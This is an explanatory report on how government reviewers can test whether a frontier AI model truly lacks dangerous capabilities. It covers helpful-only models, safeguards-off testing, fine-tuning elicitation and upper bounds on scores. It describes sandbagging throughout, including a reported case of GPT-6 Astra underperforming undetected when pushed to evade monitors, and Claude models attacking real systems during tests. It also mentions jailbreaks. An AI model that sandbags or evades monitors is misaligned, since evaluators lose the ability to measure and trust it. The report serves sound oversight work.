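# Testing models before safeguards, at training checkpoints and after fine-tuning: what government reviewers need to check a claim that an AI model is not capable of serious harm

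## How a developer argues that a model is not capable of serious harm

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the end of 2026. Before releasing one, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, and whether it could do serious damage acting on its own. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some of these models. The simplest reassurance a developer can offer these bodies is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question, even if someone tries to make it do so. To check that claim, a reviewer has to find out what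 the model can do, which may differ a good deal from what the finished product will do when asked.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

Developers usually make inability arguments as part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers now also write them for railways, aircraft and offshore platforms. The writers of a safety case include test results as evidence and must also explain why those results support the conclusion, so that a critic can identify any step that fails.

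In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the method to catastrophic risks from AI. They say the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of deployment is below an acceptable level (for example, 0.1%). An inability argument does this by claiming that the AI systems are "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". They intend this claim to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In the standard version, a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, works out how the model could cause the harm. The team then designs test tasks that stand in for those plans and shows that the model fails them even after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards.

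A developer who cannot show that a model is incapable of serious harm can make other arguments. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous if unrestricted, but claims that existing measures, such as monitoring, prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause harm despite such measures, and relies on its consistently good behaviour. Clymer and colleagues also describe deference, in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. They expected developers to move from inability arguments to control, then to trustworthiness and eventually to deference, as models grew more powerful.

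The distinction between inability and control matters most to a reviewer. When a filter blocks a dangerous answer, that supports a control argument, but the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model itself could have produced the answer.

### UK AISI's cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from UK AISI and the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, turned the inability argument into a template that a developer could fill in for offensive cyber capabilities. The template is a tree, with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk at the top. One branch covers cyber risk and splits into conventional and novel attacks. The inability argument applies only to conventional attacks. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a procedure for taking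 the system offline.

The developer breaks these down into risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

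Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must recover a hidden string of characters from a target system. One set of exercises covers finding vulnerabilities and another exploiting them. To decide what score would be worrying, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises using only internet search. Test results appear only at the bottom of the tree, for instance that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery set.

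Each step down replaces a broad claim with a narrower one, and Goemans and colleagues call the ways this can go wrong defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system happens to do badly, or a hostile state might use a private collection of vulnerabilities to train the system better than the evaluators could. The last part of the template therefore addresses whether the testers drew out the system's full ability. Unless they did, and other premises also hold, a score is not an upper bound, meaning a level of performance that the model will not exceed under stated conditions of use.

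People had been relying on this argument for some time without writing it down. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes it as implicit whenever someone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. The institute considered the template good enough for low-capability systems, but warned that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the danger thresholds. Near a threshold, a modest error in the choice of tasks or in the threshold itself can reverse the conclusion.

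### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model goes through several stages, and a tester could in principle receive a copy from any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives because the developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

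Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, train it to decline certain requests, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The order and mix of these steps vary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage at which models learn to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Post-training can therefore add ability as well as change how the model behaves, and a base model may do worse than the released one for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

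During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at particular points. The developer can also make a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

The remaining protections sit outside the weights. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists those for GPT-6 Astra, which include classifiers (smaller programs that screen for harmful exchanges) and later detection of abusive users. A safeguards-off configuration is the release model running with such outside protections disabled. Anthropic offers vetted customers an intermediate option, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser protections in biology and, eventually, cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes much the same arrangement for their successors. Mythos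 5.1 still refuses some malicious requests, and Anthropic keeps a separate helpful-only version for testing. Here, "pre-safeguard model" means any base model, helpful-only model or safeguards-off configuration.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of variant matters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received several variants built on the same checkpoint and gave them a task about evading the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The helpful-only variant refused none of the requests. An early variant with its trained refusals in place but its biological classifiers off refused 2.1%, and the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. When SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. A tester who had seen only the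 production variants would have learned that the safeguards worked on this task, but could not have measured how well the model could do it.

### Four terms for reading a test score

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would contribute to serious harm. For example, OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and a model's score can be compared with the scores of 12 PhD-level scientists.

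Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools or training. For example, an evaluator might give the model a web browser, let it run code and fine-tune it on solved examples before the scored attempt.

A model refuses when it declines a request, whether or not it could have carried it out. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If that adjustment only drops the refused questions, as SecureBio's does, the model refused about a quarter of the test.

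Sandbagging is when a model performs below its true ability on an evaluation, either as its own strategy or because it was trained to. For example, a model would be sandbagging if it gave wrong answers in a virology test because it had inferred that a high score would delay its release. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought the models of the day very unlikely to be capable of it. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform on evaluations undetected when the company's researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but it doesn't show that Astra does so of its own accord. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the internal use of Mythos 5.1. However, if a model can sandbag undetected when asked, a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence than it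 used to be.

### Where developers still claim inability

By late 2026 the leading developers no longer claimed that their models were incapable of some of the gravest harms, though they still claimed this for others. They first dropped the claim for biological risks. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give weapon-makers the kind of help that calls for its stricter ASL-3 protections, and that it deployed the model under those protections the same year.

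The same change then happened faster in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a threshold above High called Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. In July 2026 OpenAI still said that its GPT-5.6 models were below Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold, and in November it said the same of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in an assessment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

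In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI still claim only that their models lack the most extreme capabilities. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It denies, "with some uncertainty", that the model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI likewise classifies its model as High in this domain, but not Critical. In its tests for the Critical level, the model has to predict the outcomes of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse many requests in this area, it also ran several of these tests on a helpful-only version.

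| What GPT-6 Astra had to predict | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | not reported |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus and its host's DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Removing refusals barely changed these scores, and in one case the helpful-only version did worse, so refusals seem unlikely to explain the shortfall on those three tests. The thresholds are the weaker part of the argument. OpenAI calls them preliminary and admits that they are difficult to set. For the three newer tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A different panel might have chosen different thresholds, although the scores on those three tests fell well short of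 the ones used.

OpenAI and Anthropic now make different claims about whether their models can automate AI research. OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level in "AI self-improvement" while GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Anthropic held in September that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers. For a weaker model, a developer can argue by comparison with a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 stays under the research threshold, noting that it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This shortcut is reasonable, but any error in measuring the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

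Developers also claim inability as part of other kinds of argument. The first claim about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### Why capability still has to be measured

Even after a developer admits that a model is dangerous without safeguards, testers still need to measure how dangerous it is, because that determines how strong the safeguards must be. If they underestimate the model, it will be released with safeguards designed for a less capable one. OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity triggered requirements for both development and release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both while it strengthened its protections. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on some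 older models because the model was significantly less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks.

UK AISI expects arguments based on safeguards to keep relying on some claims about what a model cannot do. For instance, a developer who says that filters will stop people from misusing a model to cause serious harm also has to argue that the model is not capable of deliberately causing that harm by itself.

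A reviewer who sees a low score has to consider several explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused questions it could have answered, or it may have sandbagged. The testers may also have prompted it badly, given it too few tools or built a poor test. One of OpenAI's results shows how hard these explanations can be to tell apart. On a test of which protein designs would bind to a target, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A helpful-only version also scored 0.0%, which is evidence against refusal. The test had a flaw that let some interim checkpoints infer from a variable's name that exactly one design in each set of five worked, but that hint should raise scores. OpenAI has since retired the test. The zero could still reflect real inability, weak elicitation or sandbagging, and a reviewer with only the released model could not have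 discounted refusal either.

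## When a test score counts as an upper bound

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking exercises. The 20% score measures how one version of the model performed with the testers' prompts and tools. Leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked answers, it is a lower bound on the model's ability. An argument that the model is incapable requires an upper bound, and the 80 failures do not provide one, because the testers may have missed a better way of using the model.

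*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much testers can miss. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (bugs that let data spill past the memory set aside for it) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. The model then exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

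OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. (Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.) But OpenAI still has to decide whether a model is below a danger threshold, so it needs an argument that connects the lower bound to some kind of upper bound.

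*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer 2025, Redwood Research) defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The bound may no longer hold if the deployment changes, for example if the developer starts letting customers fine-tune the model.

### From "it failed our tests" to "it cannot do this"

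To conclude from a low score that a model cannot cause a given harm, a reviewer has to accept five further premises:

1. The tasks represent the harm.
2. The tested version is at least as capable as any version an attacker could obtain.
3. The testers' elicitation is at least as strong as the attacker's.
4. The model is not sandbagging.
5. The margin between the score and the danger threshold covers later improvements in tools and prompting.

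Proxy tasks can differ considerably from the harm they stand in for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of using a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen to represent an amateur's attempt to build a biological weapon. It also says thresholds tend to be vague. If the threshold is that a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, someone has to define "meaningfully" before anyone can write the questions. Barnett and Thiergart raise the more serious objection that testers may not think of the right danger at all. For example, a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people miss.

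Reviewers need information and time to fix badly chosen tasks, and deeper access to the model does little to help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that seeing a developer's internal results and methods can help outsiders find blind spots and poorly set thresholds. They also say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests. Government reviewers may have an advantage in choosing tasks, because states keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities for this reason.

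The premise about the tested version fails if safeguards lower the score and an attacker can remove them. Google DeepMind notes that fine-tuning easily removes current safeguards from a stolen or openly released model. It concludes that tests meant to set an upper bound should use models whose capabilities aren't suppressed by mitigations. Testing a helpful-only model with the external filters switched off meets most of this objection. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, and OpenAI (2026) says that some external cyber evaluations lower the safeguards to measure underlying capability.

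Refusals may also conceal more capability in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that the gap in estimated dangerous capability between versions with and without safeguards widened with model size in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. This evidence is indirect because the researchers calculated their estimates by multiplying how often a model answered dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones.

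Testers can also have the wrong model. In December 2024 Mowshowitz complained, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the tests in OpenAI's o1 system card were largely not run on o1. To rule this out, a reviewer needs the release candidate, or a late checkpoint and an account of what the developer changed afterwards.

Elicitation is harder to check, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model. Goemans and colleagues set the standard according to the attacker's skill, so a modest effort may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, they want testers to keep revising prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little improvement and the model no longer fails for spurious reasons. Google DeepMind sees no clear stopping point, since some further technique can always raise the score, and suspects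 that requiring testers always to outdo the attacker would be too conservative. That may be a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but if the testers try less hard than the attacker will, their score is not an upper bound unless the margin makes up the difference.

Giving testers fine-tuning access answers this objection if the attacker could also fine-tune and the testers train the model about as well as the attacker would. Developers do not always give enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the testers' training was good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for its approach to elicitation. The framework linked the testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers, but did not state what those resources were or how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

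A model that sandbags can defeat even skilled testers. Testing a helpful-only version does not rule out sandbagging, because a model that no longer refuses can still give wrong answers on purpose. Fine-tuning on the tested task works better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), it restored full performance in models that researchers had trained to underperform. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that matched fine-tuning by working on a model's internals. Checkpoints could provide supporting evidence. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching for abrupt jumps in ability across a family of models, and a reviewer with checkpoints could look for similar jumps within one training run.

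Finally, a bound that holds on the day of the test may fail a few months later. Clymer and colleagues say that developers must show a large margin of safety, because it is hard to rule out that better scaffolds will make a model dangerous. According to Google DeepMind, developers express such margins in months or in "effective compute", and set a warning score that a model should reach well before the danger threshold. Nobody knows how large the margin should be. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same vulnerabilities rose from 5% to 100%, so no threshold on that test would have left enough room.

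Even the deepest access before release cannot resolve this objection. The reviewer needs continued access to the same model to repeat the tests when methods improve. Clymer proposes treating a deployment as a series of periods in which conditions stay roughly fixed, with a new evaluation for each. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it if a later test goes badly.

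### What people can extract and what the model might do by itself

A developer may worry that people will misuse the model or that the model will cause harm without anyone asking it to. Clymer argues that these worries call for different kinds of elicitation, though testers use many of the same techniques for both.

*Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from the model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. The testers stand in for the adversary, so the reviewer can check whether the testers have at least as much labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are each probably more skilled.

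*Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what the model might do if something in real use unlocks behaviour that the tests did not. There may be no attacker in this case, so comparing the testers with one doesn't help. The developer instead tests a version of the model that should be at least as dangerous as the real one could turn out to be. For example, if the real model might be sandbagging, the developer tries to train that out and then tests the resulting model.

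Clymer describes two ways of doing this. The one that takes less work is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons why a model might underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating what a human would write, and argues that helpful-only training has removed them. This argument is plausible for an aversion that shows up across many tasks, because the training will include some of those tasks. It is less plausible for a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks, since the training may never include them.

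The other way is to fine-tune the model on the particular dangerous ability. Clymer thinks there is good reason to expect this to work, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model may learn from few examples, much as a little training can remove refusals. But the argument holds only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

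Each condition can fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags only on a test task about colluding with other AI systems, the training may not remove the sandbagging. Human demonstrations may also be a poor training signal, because people cannot demonstrate a strategy they have not thought of. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that learned to imitate those people might therefore do worse than it would by working in its own way. Reinforcement learning does not need human demonstrations, but a model could avoid trying its best strategies during training, so that they are never rewarded.

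A single score can therefore be a reasonable upper bound on misuse without being one on what the model might do by itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators only have to find what people could elicit, while a misaligned model might use abilities that no human tester discovered. Goemans and colleagues accordingly treat sandbagging as less relevant to misuse. It still matters somewhat, because a model that does badly only when it recognises a test would use its full ability for a real attacker.

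In 2025 Clymer did not think that models could sandbag in such a targeted way, and said that if a developer could show they couldn't, prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. This is much harder to show for the latest models, because GPT-6 Astra was found to be able to underperform undetected when instructed to.

### Which access fits which threat

A reviewer does not need every kind of access for every claim, because the bound depends on who is using the model and how. OpenAI's framework similarly says that testing should reflect the access attackers are likely to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

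| Threat | What becomes possible | Least access a reviewer needs | What could still break the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Prompting, adding tools and looking for ways around refusals | Helpful-only model with outside filters off, and good tools | Better prompts or tools after release |
| Customer with a fine-tuning service | Training on the customer's own examples, within the provider's limits | Fine-tuning with at least the same freedom | A customer with better training examples |
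| Thief of the weights | Unlimited training and use, with no monitoring | Fine-tuning without the provider's restrictions, on a budget like the thief's | A state with private data and rare skills |
| Open-weight release | The same for everyone, with no way to recall the model | The same fine-tuning access, and a much larger margin | Years of published improvements |
| Model that hides ability | Poor results in tests and better ones in deployment | Fine-tuning on the task, with checkpoints as supporting evidence | Strategies that testers cannot demonstrate or reward |

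Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable when users can modify the model, either because its weights are public or because the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, as Microsoft's Azure does for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning tests also matter for models the developer intends to keep closed, because their weights could be stolen. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. A developer that leaves fine-tuning out of its tests has to argue that nobody capable of misusing the weights will obtain them. That is a claim about the company's security, and a reviewer should ask for separate evidence of it.

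An upper bound on capability is hardest to establish for open-weight models. A red team might outwork a small group of criminals, but Clymer doubts that any developer could find a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community". Once the weights are public, the developer also can no longer respond if a later test shows that the model has become dangerous.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer and a government reviewer agree that a model is dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of 200 cyber tasks. The release model scores 12%. A helpful-only version scores 31%, and 47% after the testers fine-tune it on similar tasks outside the set.

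If the reviewer has only the release model, the 12% score applies only to the product, which solved 24 of the 200 tasks with its safeguards on and with these prompts and tools. The score is 38 points below the threshold, but the reviewer cannot tell how much of that gap comes from refusals, so the result cannot support the claim that the model is incapable.

The 31% result shows that the release model's score understated, by at least 19 points, what a closely related version could do. If the testers' prompts and tools were as good as an ordinary user's, the reviewer can offer 31% as a provisional upper bound for someone who gets past the safeguards but cannot train the model. That leaves a margin of 19 points for better tools. The bound does not cover someone who steals the model or a customer with a fine-tuning service.

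From the 47% score, the reviewer can conclude that someone who can fine-tune the model may reach at least that level, but not that such a person would stay below 50%. The model solved 94 of the 200 tasks, six short of the threshold, and chance alone could account for the difference. If the tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 54%. At the same score, the testers would need about 750 tasks before even a one-sided 95% upper limit fell below 50%, and they would still have to consider attackers with better training examples.

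The same 47% is more reassuring about ordinary users, because it includes the benefit of training that they cannot do. It provides no extra margin against someone who steals the model, because a thief can do that training.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal one it already had, so the 16-point gain does not prove that the model was sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. The difference matters to a reviewer who wants to know whether the model is deceptive, but much less to one who is worried about theft, since a thief could teach the model the same skill.

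Given these results, the reviewer should reject the inability argument as it applies to anyone who can fine-tune the model. The developer could respond by strengthening its safeguards and security as if the model had reached the threshold. If fine-tuning had raised the score only from 31% to 33%, the developer's case would be much stronger, because a serious attempt to improve the model would have achieved very little.

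OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra similarly, though without a single numerical threshold. In August 2026, it said that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It judged only later that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI therefore stopped relying on the claim that the model was incapable before it had shown that the model was dangerous, which is the right order if the developer bears the burden of proof.

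### Can a few testers match millions of users?

A common objection is that no short test can match what happens after release. A small team might test a model for a week, while millions of people may use it for months after release. These users will try far more prompts than any team could, and some will build better tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability under current methods.

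One reply is that the testers' effort should be compared with that of the few users who are trying to build weapons or break into power stations, not with the effort of all users combined. Those few do not have everyone else working for them. They can use techniques that other users publish, but so can the testers. This is why Clymer thinks the red team of 100 contractors could keep up with lone-wolf terrorists, even though the open-source community as a whole is more capable than the red team.

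Testers can also have advantages that users lack. With a helpful-only model, they don't have to spend days looking for a way around refusals. They can also fine-tune the model directly for the dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues also list access to the model's raw reasoning, which can help testers tell a refusal from a real failure. Another advantage on their list is access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which allow more precise estimates than sampling its answers. A small team with these advantages could plausibly get more out of a model than a much larger number of people using the public product.

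Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They say fine-tuning and access to models without safety training might give evaluators this advantage. But they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to bring out the models' full capabilities. They also note that evaluators lose the advantage if the weights leak, because attackers are then on nearly the same footing.

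The objection therefore rules out a permanent upper bound that applies to everyone, but not a narrower one, such as the claim that a criminal group without access to the weights could not reach the danger threshold using the methods known at the time of the test. Even this claim depends on testers receiving the advantages, and often they do not. Charnock and colleagues found that developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

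## Models without refusal training or with safeguards switched off

A tester with only black-box access, who sees none of the model's internals, can still receive a model that doesn't refuse, because the developer can put a different version behind the same interface. Charnock and colleagues accordingly place helpful-only models and disabled classifiers at the black-box level of access. "A model without safeguards" can mean three different things, and a reviewer can learn something different from each.

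### Three versions and what each can show

A base model, which has had no refusal training, takes no extra work to make and is best suited to testing what a model knows. For example, a developer might claim to have removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. If the base model can still complete detailed passages about those viruses, the removal failed. Someone testing the finished product might see only refusals and miss the failure.

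According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company creates helpful-only models through post-training. A developer could leave refusals out of post-training or train them out of the finished model. An inability argument depends mostly on the helpful-only version, because it comes closest to showing how well the model performs when it makes a real attempt at a harmful task.

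Testing a model with its safeguards switched off requires no extra training, but the model can still refuse requests. The results show what people could get from the model if they evaded the filters or if the developer exempted them. A test of maximum capability usually also needs a helpful-only model.

A developer can disable a cyber classifier but leave all of the model's trained refusals in place, so a reviewer who is told that the safeguards were off should ask which ones.

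Some tests should leave the model's refusals in place. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part. A helpful-only model would have done more of the tasks, but helpful-only training changes how a model behaves, which is what the study was testing. Keeping the refusals meant the study could not show what a model would have done in the tasks it refused.

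### How a capable model gets a low score

Suppose testers give a model a practice network and award a point for each of five steps: mapping the network, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, taking over a second machine and copying a protected file. The model can do all five, but it completes the first two and then refuses to write the exploit. The last two steps depend on that code, so this one refusal lowers its score from 5 to 2.

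The model has the same ability in two more runs. In one, it doesn't refuse, but it describes the flaw in general terms and leaves out the working code. It scores 2 again, and a reviewer counting refusals would find none. In the other, it writes the code, but a filter blocks the message before anything reaches the network, so the tester sees an error and records another 2.

Even rare refusals matter in long tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of declining each request and any refusal ends the run, it will get through 50 requests only 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). That is close to the rate SecureBio measured for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can often rephrase a request and carry on, so refusals should end fewer runs in practice. But a short quiz with no refusals is weak evidence that refusals won't disrupt a task that takes hundreds of steps.

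Testers sometimes correct a score for refusals by dropping the refused questions, which assumes that those questions were about as hard for the model as the others. OpenAI's adjusted score of 63% for GPT-6 Astra on TroubleshootingBench is right only if that assumption holds. The model seems to have refused about a quarter of the questions, so its overall score could have been anywhere from 48%, if it had got all of those wrong, to 72%, if it had got them all right. The refused questions may well have been harder, because a model is more likely to refuse questions that come close to real weapons work. Testers could replace the 24-point range with a measurement by giving all 156 questions to a helpful-only version.

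### Results with and without safeguards

OpenAI reports that before it released GPT-5 in 2025, outside cybersecurity and biosecurity organisations tested models with and without safety mitigations. In 2026 the company ran three biological prediction tests on both the release version and a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra, and the scores barely differed.

A request to predict the outcome of an experiment may not look harmful enough for a model to refuse, but SecureBio's task on evading DNA screening clearly does. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request in that task, so the result depended on which version was tested. If testers had counted each refusal as a failure, those variants would have scored zero however capable the underlying model was.

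How much a helpful-only model adds depends on the test. A reviewer can estimate this roughly beforehand by counting the release model's refusals and reading a sample of its answers. If the release model almost never refuses and its answers are complete, testing the helpful-only model will probably add little. If it refuses to answer a quarter of the questions, the reviewer should not accept a claim of inability without the helpful-only result.

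OpenAI also used helpful-only models in a less standardised way. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of biology experts to work through their own scenarios from start to finish. The experts scored how much the model could help someone like themselves and how much it could help a novice. They also noted where it gave real help with individual steps and where it gave only less useful summaries. With the release model, many of these scenarios might have ended at the first refusal, leaving the experts with nothing further to judge.

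Expert judgements of this kind can catch dangers that a fixed set of questions misses. They are weaker evidence about novices, because an expert may unknowingly fill a gap in the instructions that would stop a beginner. A panel could also underestimate the danger by dismissing as obvious some advice that a beginner needs. OpenAI used the panel's scores to supplement its other evaluations, which seems appropriate.

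### When a pre-safeguard score misleads

The training that produces a helpful-only model may change more than its refusals. If the developer trains refusals out of a finished model, the extra training may damage other skills. If the developer instead starts from an earlier copy, the helpful-only version may lack improvements that the release model received later. The helpful-only version could also be more capable than the release model, for example if safety training made the release model vague about chemistry in general. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than the release model at predicting the effects of mutations, which could be due to slight damage or chance.

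Testers can check whether the helpful-only version is less capable than the release model by giving both harmless tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones, such as finding bugs in ordinary software. If the helpful-only version does worse, its score on the dangerous tasks probably understates what the release model could do. The reviewer should then use the higher of the two scores on each dangerous test and ask the developer how it made the helpful-only version.

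Hidden underperformance is harder to detect than refusal. Training a model not to refuse rewards it for answering, but can reward good answers over bad ones only if the trainer can tell them apart. Few people can tell a sound laboratory protocol from one with a subtle fault. A model that used to refuse might therefore learn to give a vague or faulty protocol instead, and the developer could report a refusal rate of zero. The model's capability score would then be too low, whether or not it had a strategy to deceive.

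The model's written reasoning can help reveal sandbagging, and OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to it for this purpose. But a model's account of itself isn't always reliable. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic later concluded that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed. Reviewers should be similarly careful about treating "I don't know how to do this" in a model's reasoning as proof that the model lacks the ability.

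Base models often fail tests because they continue the text of a question instead of answering it. If a tester asks one why an experiment went wrong, it may write three more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Testers can reduce this problem by putting several solved examples before the question. This works reasonably well for short answers but badly for tasks in which the model must run commands for hours. A low score from a base model may therefore only show that it didn't do what the tester asked, though a high score is good evidence of dangerous knowledge.

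Testers without any of these versions may still have a jailbreak, a way of prompting the release model that gets past its refusals. If it works on nearly every question, it can stand in for a helpful-only model. Many jailbreaks use strange role-play or encoded text, which could lower the model's performance, so testers should check that it does as well on harmless tasks with the jailbreak as without it. They should also check that the filters aren't still cutting off answers.

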